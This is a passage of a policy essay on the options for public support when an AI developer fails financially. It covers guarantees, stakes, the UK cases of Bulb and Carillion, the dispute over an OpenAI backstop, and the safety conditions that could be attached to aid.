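| Advance resolution plan | Time, because officials know what to keep running | Little in advance, but the plan still needs cash on the day |

With a guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower doesn't. Suppose it guarantees a $10 billion loan, there is a 20% chance of default, and the lender would recover 40% of its money after a default. The expected cost is:

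0.20 × (1 − 0.40) × $10 billion = $1.2 billion

A loan guarantee is politically easier than a grant because the government pays nothing when it signs, although US budget rules require agencies to record the expected loss at the start. The results of individual loans vary widely. The US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar-panel maker Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it nine years early.

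A purchase commitment works best when the government wants the product anyway. In 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the mining company MP Materials a ten-year minimum price for the metals used in magnets. It also invested $400 million in the company for an effective 15% stake, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A similar commitment to buy AI services would give a developer income to borrow against, but it would help little if the developer lost money on every request.

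The government can also buy shares. It took stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis and sold them once the companies had recovered. It put about $80 billion into the car industry and got back about $70 billion. It has since invested in companies that were not close to collapse, buying nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Of that, $5.7 billion was grant money the government had already awarded but not paid (IBTimes UK, *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, 2026).

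Owning a stake in a developer gives a government a conflict of interest. IBTimes UK notes that a government that owned part of Nvidia would also be deciding where Nvidia could export its chips. Similarly, a government that owned part of an AI developer might have to decide whether to delay a model whose release would raise the value of its shares.

A public takeover is the most far-reaching option. The UK nationalized the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, after five months of emergency lending and no acceptable private buyer. A government could buy a developer's weights and computers this way but could not make the researchers stay. If it offered ordinary public salaries, so many might soon leave that nobody on its staff would know how to repair the model.

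### Bulb and Carillion

Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.5 million UK households when it failed in November 2021. Wholesale energy prices had risen above what the regulator let suppliers charge. In the same crisis, 28 smaller suppliers with about 2.4 million customers failed, and the regulator appointed competitors to take over their customers. Households paid for this through their energy bills, at a total cost of about £2.7 billion. Bulb was too large for the same approach, because a competitor would have lost money on every customer it took.

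A court instead put Bulb into special administration, in which the administrator's first duty is to keep supplying customers and the government can lend the money to do so. Octopus Energy took over Bulb's customers 13 months later, in December 2022. By early 2023 the government had provided about £3 billion. The National Audit Office, which examines UK public spending, reported that the government expected to recover all but about £246 million of it.

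That is roughly £2,000 per customer in cash and £160 in expected final cost. Four months earlier, official forecasters had estimated the cost at £6.5 billion. The government had decided not to buy Bulb's energy in advance at fixed prices, so the cost rose and fell with market prices.

An administrator running an AI service would be similarly exposed to the price of computing, though that price might fall. The crisis that ruined Bulb also made energy expensive, whereas a slump in AI would probably leave cloud companies with idle chips, which could lower the price of computing. If only one developer failed while computing was scarce, the administrator would have to pay the full price.

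Carillion cleaned hospitals, served school meals, maintained prisons and constructed buildings under about 420 UK public contracts. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with £29 million in cash and nearly £7 billion of liabilities, after the government declined to lend to it. A public official, the Official Receiver, took charge and used public money to pay staff and suppliers while other contractors took over the work. Nearly 14,000 jobs continued and about 2,800 people lost theirs. The National Audit Office put the expected cost to taxpayers at £148 million.

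Carillion's shareholders lost everything, and its lenders and suppliers lost most of what they were owed. Most of its services continued, but its construction work did not, and two large hospitals it had been building opened years late. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep serving its current model and stop training the next one.

An AI developer is harder to replace than a cleaning contractor, whose successor can hire the same cleaners and start work the next morning. A rival AI developer that takes over the customers normally moves them to its own model, so they have to retest their products. To keep the old model running in the meantime, an administrator would need some of the failed developer's engineers, and would have to offer them enough to stay in a job that will soon end.

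Neither the US nor the UK has a special administration procedure for AI developers. The US government could instead lend to a developer in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, as it did to General Motors in 2009. General Motors' shareholders lost their investment, and a new company took over its factories.

### Plans made in advance, and the missing cash

After Carillion collapsed, the UK government began requiring suppliers with critical public contracts to provide resolution information, which explains how their corporate group is organized, lists their public contracts and identifies the staff, systems and subcontractors each contract depends on. Officials then already have these details if a supplier fails. An AI developer might not be covered if departments buy its model through a cloud company, because the cloud company would hold the contract.

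Large banks have had to write more detailed plans since the 2008 crisis. In the United States, these plans, known as living wills, explain how a bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. Their best-known weakness is emergency cash, because someone has to supply enough during a run to keep essential services going while the bank closes. In *Bridge to nowhere*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, experts warned that a US plan to rely first on bankruptcy had not adequately dealt with this problem.

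A plan for handling a company's failure is incomplete if it depends on emergency legislation, as the rescue of Credit Suisse showed in March 2023. Swiss law had required the bank to prepare for its own failure, and the authorities had a plan for winding it up. Instead, they arranged a sale to UBS over one weekend. The government used emergency powers to guarantee up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans because Switzerland had no standing arrangement for such guarantees. The guarantee ended that August without a loss to taxpayers.

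An AI developer's plan should start with the first two weeks of a failure. It should give the daily cost of running the service with training stopped, the suppliers that would want payment in advance, and the source of the money. The amount may be modest by banking standards, because the developer has no depositors to repay. The plan should also include a list of the copies of the model weights and contact details for customers who can't safely lose the service. A government could require such a plan from any developer that sells AI to public bodies, and would learn a good deal from the plans even if the developers never failed.

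### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

The American dispute began on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips for its expansion. Asked to explain, she referred to a "backstop" that would guarantee the financing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. Such a guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, but taxpayers would have had to repay the lenders if OpenAI could not.

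Friar withdrew the remark almost immediately. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* quotes his reason: "If one fails, others will take its place." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that if it got its plans wrong, "that's on us" (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025). On November 7 anonymous officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not on the table (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

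OpenAI had asked for public help nine days before Friar spoke. In a submission to the White House on October 27, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for companies that make transformers and other electrical equipment. Altman's denial fits the proposed aid to equipment manufacturers, but it fits the tax credit less well, because the credit would have lowered the cost of the computers OpenAI uses, whoever owned them.

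In a letter dated November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren told the White House that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have no choice but to rescue it. She asked whether anyone in the administration had prepared a plan for an explicit or implicit backstop and, if so, how taxpayers would share in the benefits. Warren cites OpenAI's deals and lobbying as evidence, but these would look much the same if the company only wanted cheaper computers.

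In June 2026 the discussion moved to public ownership. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that OpenAI might give the government shares for a fund that would pay citizens. Later reports put the stake at 5%, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's March valuation. SAN reported that Altman wanted other developers to contribute the same share, but none had publicly agreed. In July Altman said that reports of the 5% offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*).

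A gift of shares would bring OpenAI no money, so it would not be a bailout. The Decoder warns that it could lead to one, because the government would lose money if the company failed. A 5% stake would create only a weak financial incentive for a rescue, since the government would gain five cents for every dollar it added to OpenAI's value. The political incentive might be stronger if millions of voters were already receiving payments from the fund. Senator Bernie Sanders's rival proposal, a one-time 50% tax payable in shares of the largest AI companies, would give the government a much larger financial interest and seats on their boards.

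Officials have continued to play down the need for any rescue. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a risk to the whole economy, according to Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026). In November Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that some AI companies were heavily indebted but that well-funded companies might step in if one got into trouble, TMTPost's *哈塞特反驳AI融资担忧，称该行业不存在被全面抛售的风险* reported. Later that month he called Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits "through the roof", according to Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble*. But Anthropic had an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as the same article notes, and OpenAI was losing far more, so his reassurance deserves little weight.

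Opponents of a bailout want Congress to rule one out before a crisis. According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, House progressives led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a resolution in October 2026 declaring that Congress must refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory help to companies facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, and must instead support the people harmed. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control. The advocacy group Revolving Door Project went further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), which asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances.

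The resolution would not bind anyone even if it passed. But taken literally, its wording could be used to argue against paying a Carillion-style liquidator to keep a hospital's AI service running for a few weeks, because the money would pass through an insolvent company. An exception for services and security that gave nothing to shareholders or lenders would allow such payments without weakening the opposition to bailouts.

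Some critics think a less visible rescue has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count as covert a bill that would speed up energy projects and data centers, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. They also point to a White House request on November 12 that agencies limit companies' liability for cyberattacks.

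The permitting bill is hard to call a bailout, because it would help healthy companies at least as much as failing ones and wouldn't help a developer pay for cloud computing next month. The liability limits matter more for safety, because they would reduce what a developer loses when its model does harm, and a developer with little money left already has too little at stake.

### Whether a collapse is worth preventing

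Politicians have little to gain by defending bailouts in advance, so there is little public argument for support. OpenAI's Sarah Friar came closest to making one when she described AI as a national strategic asset and mentioned competition with China, in remarks transcribed in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop” or “guarantee* (2025). That is an argument for having strong AI developers, but it doesn't show that any particular one has to survive.

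Dependence on the service is a better argument for support, but it varies widely between users. In *Bubbel Trubbel*, a discussion published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that little keeps people with one chatbot. If a user complains to Claude about the price, it will suggest ChatGPT and provide a file and instructions for moving. Businesses that have built products on a model can't leave so easily, and some would need weeks to switch.

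Marcus opposes a rescue of OpenAI, arguing that Google and Anthropic are doing fine without government money. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues more generally that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Bulb's failure showed that competitors may be unable or unwilling to take on a large company's customers all at once. But it did not make gas cheaper for Bulb's competitors, whereas an AI developer's rivals could rent the computers it had stopped using. The shortage of capacity would probably last weeks or months, which supports paying for a short transition rather than a permanent rescue.

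Rivals are less reliable if they are in financial trouble too. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The cloud company CoreWeave, which supplies several developers, had about $50 billion of debt in November 2026, and some of its bonds were yielding nearly 18%.

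Based on these figures, a cloud company might need an administrator before any large developer does. Its failure could interrupt several developers at once. But its data centers would still have paying customers, so an administrator could probably keep them running for much less than it would cost to repay the company's lenders.

Supporters of a rescue can also appeal to national security, since a foreign buyer might want the weights or a thief might steal them if they are unguarded. However, the US government can already block foreign purchases without spending money on the company. Guarding the weights for two years cost $12 million in the earlier example, a tiny fraction of what a large developer spends in a month. Horowitz, a conservative opponent of bailouts, accepts that AI matters for national security but argues that its importance can't become a "blank check" for companies that borrowed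 too much.

A safety team is hard to replace because its members know the weaknesses of a particular model and the ways people have tried to exploit them, and much of this may not be written down. If the team breaks up, the model's next owner has to learn it again. A government rescue could keep the team together, but it would probably come too late. The best staff of failing Swedish firms began leaving about three years before bankruptcy, and a developer may already have moved its safety researchers to product work.

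Some of the researchers would also do the same work at another developer, on models that more people use. A government could directly fund the team needed to look after the old model. At the roughly $900,000 a year that Disney expects to pay each of Character.AI's former staff, 50 people would cost $45 million a year. That is expensive for a public body, but less than the cash OpenAI loses in half a day at its average rate for 2026.

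The main argument against rescue is that it rewards recklessness. Suppose a developer can sign a computing contract that will earn its owners $10 billion if demand is strong and lose them $12 billion if it isn't, with equal chances. On average they would lose $1 billion, so they should refuse. If they expect the government to cover half of any loss, the calculation becomes:

0.5 × $10 billion − 0.5 × $6 billion = $2 billion

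They would now sign, and taxpayers would lose $3 billion on average. This incentive appears long before anyone asks for a rescue, so opponents want a firm refusal now.

The UK's handling of Carillion avoided most of this problem, because the company's owners and lenders had no reason to expect their money back. Lenders have to lose money as well as shareholders, or they will keep lending to risky developers at low interest rates. Customers can become careless too. A bank that expects the government to keep its AI supplier running has less reason to pay for a second supplier. Customers with the means to prepare should therefore pay a share of the cost of any emergency service.

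Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, add a political objection. They argue that Barack Obama's administration suffered because voters thought it had rescued bankers, punished almost nobody and left ordinary people to cope alone. They are advising Democrats on how to win elections, but their argument also matters for policy. A government that uses up its political support rescuing shareholders may find it harder to get money for the people the failure has hurt.

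Some safety advocates would welcome a collapse. Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that developers short of money would be less able to resist limits, journalists would turn against them, and public anger over wasted money could unite groups that rarely cooperate. Remmelt would rather campaign during a crash than wait for an AI accident, which might kill many people and would show that the models were already dangerous.

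Readers of the essay doubted that a crash would restrain the industry for long. One pointed out that developers can cut training costs quickly, while cloud companies would be left with too many chips and have to rent them out cheaply. Another expected larger companies to buy any developer that failed. Remmelt conceded that cheap computing was worrying, because the remaining researchers might use it to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

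*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* makes nearly the opposite prediction about politics. It argues that a crash would make warnings about powerful AI look like sales talk, so safety research would lose funding, recruits and public attention. But researchers would have more time, because a crash would mean that current methods were not leading to AI that matches people at most tasks.

AI has improved a great deal since those two essays appeared, which weakens both arguments. A company can now go bankrupt because it borrowed too much or lost customers to a better model, even while the technology advances. Such a failure would be less embarrassing for people who warn about AI, but it would also delay AI progress less, because the surviving developers would have cheaper chips and could hire the failed developer's researchers.

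A crash is a dangerous time to start writing rules. Developers under financial pressure are likely to neglect some of their safety work first, and the stricter duties in California's law lapse when a developer's revenue falls far enough. Advocates who expect a crash would do better to get the rules passed beforehand and make sure they still apply to a company with no revenue.

### Safety conditions and how to enforce them

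Aid gives a government unusual influence over a developer when fines have little effect because the company has no money to pay them. Large technology companies have already voluntarily promised much of what the government would want to ask for. On September 29, 2026, several of them signed a White House accord with four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, internal teams that test those checks, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors that makes sure problems get fixed. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A loan agreement could make the same controls legally binding.

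| Condition | What an inspector can check | If the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an agreed number of people on monitoring, security and incident response | Payroll and duty rosters each month | The government pays those staff directly and deducts the cost from the aid |
| Guard the weights and list every copy | Access logs, and trial break-ins by outside testers | A custodian takes over the weights |
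| Release no more capable model until outside testers approve it | Test results, and cloud suppliers' records of computer use | Money for development stops |
| Pay no dividends, share buybacks or executive bonuses | Bank records | The recipients have to repay the money |
| Help customers leave | Exports that customers have tried out themselves | An administrator replaces the managers |

Any condition a government sets on new models has to suit the purpose of its aid. A developer that is winding down can stop training altogether. One that is supposed to recover and repay a loan will need to release better models, so a complete ban on training them would prevent it from repaying.

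Someone also needs to monitor the developer from inside the company, because monthly reports would arrive too late if the security team resigned. Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that Hassett has endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent observers inside developers while they train models, and that he compared them to bank supervisors. A developer that receives public money would find it hard to refuse such observers.

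Government support for a failing developer should not include protection from lawsuits. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that developers should remain liable for what they build, and called liability the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. That is too optimistic for an insolvent company, which can't pay large damages. But a waiver would also protect the company after it had recovered and could pay them.

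The hardest part is making the threat to cut off aid believable. If the government supports a service because hospitals need it, the developer's managers know that the government won't stop paying over a missed safety target. The agreement can solve this by separating the payments. If the aid is $100 million a month, the government could pay $70 million directly to the cloud supplier and the staff who run the service and its safeguards, whatever the managers did. It would pay the other $30 million, for developing products, only after inspectors had approved the previous month's safety work.

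If a developer seriously breaches the terms of its aid, its managers and owners should lose control while the service continues. The government could arrange this through a golden share, which carries a veto but no normal stake in the profits. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel that lets it block plant closures and some other decisions. A golden share in a developer could let the government veto selling the weights or closing a safety team, and appoint an administrator if the company ignored the veto. Lenders would have to agree to this arrangement when the aid begins, because some may have a prior claim on the developer's assets.

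The government might also use its influence to weaken safeguards. Anthropic had the financial strength to refuse the Pentagon's demands over military use, but a developer that needed next month's payment from the same government probably would not. Congress could reduce this risk by giving control of the aid to an agency that doesn't use the developer's models, and by requiring that agency to publish any instruction that would loosen a safeguard.
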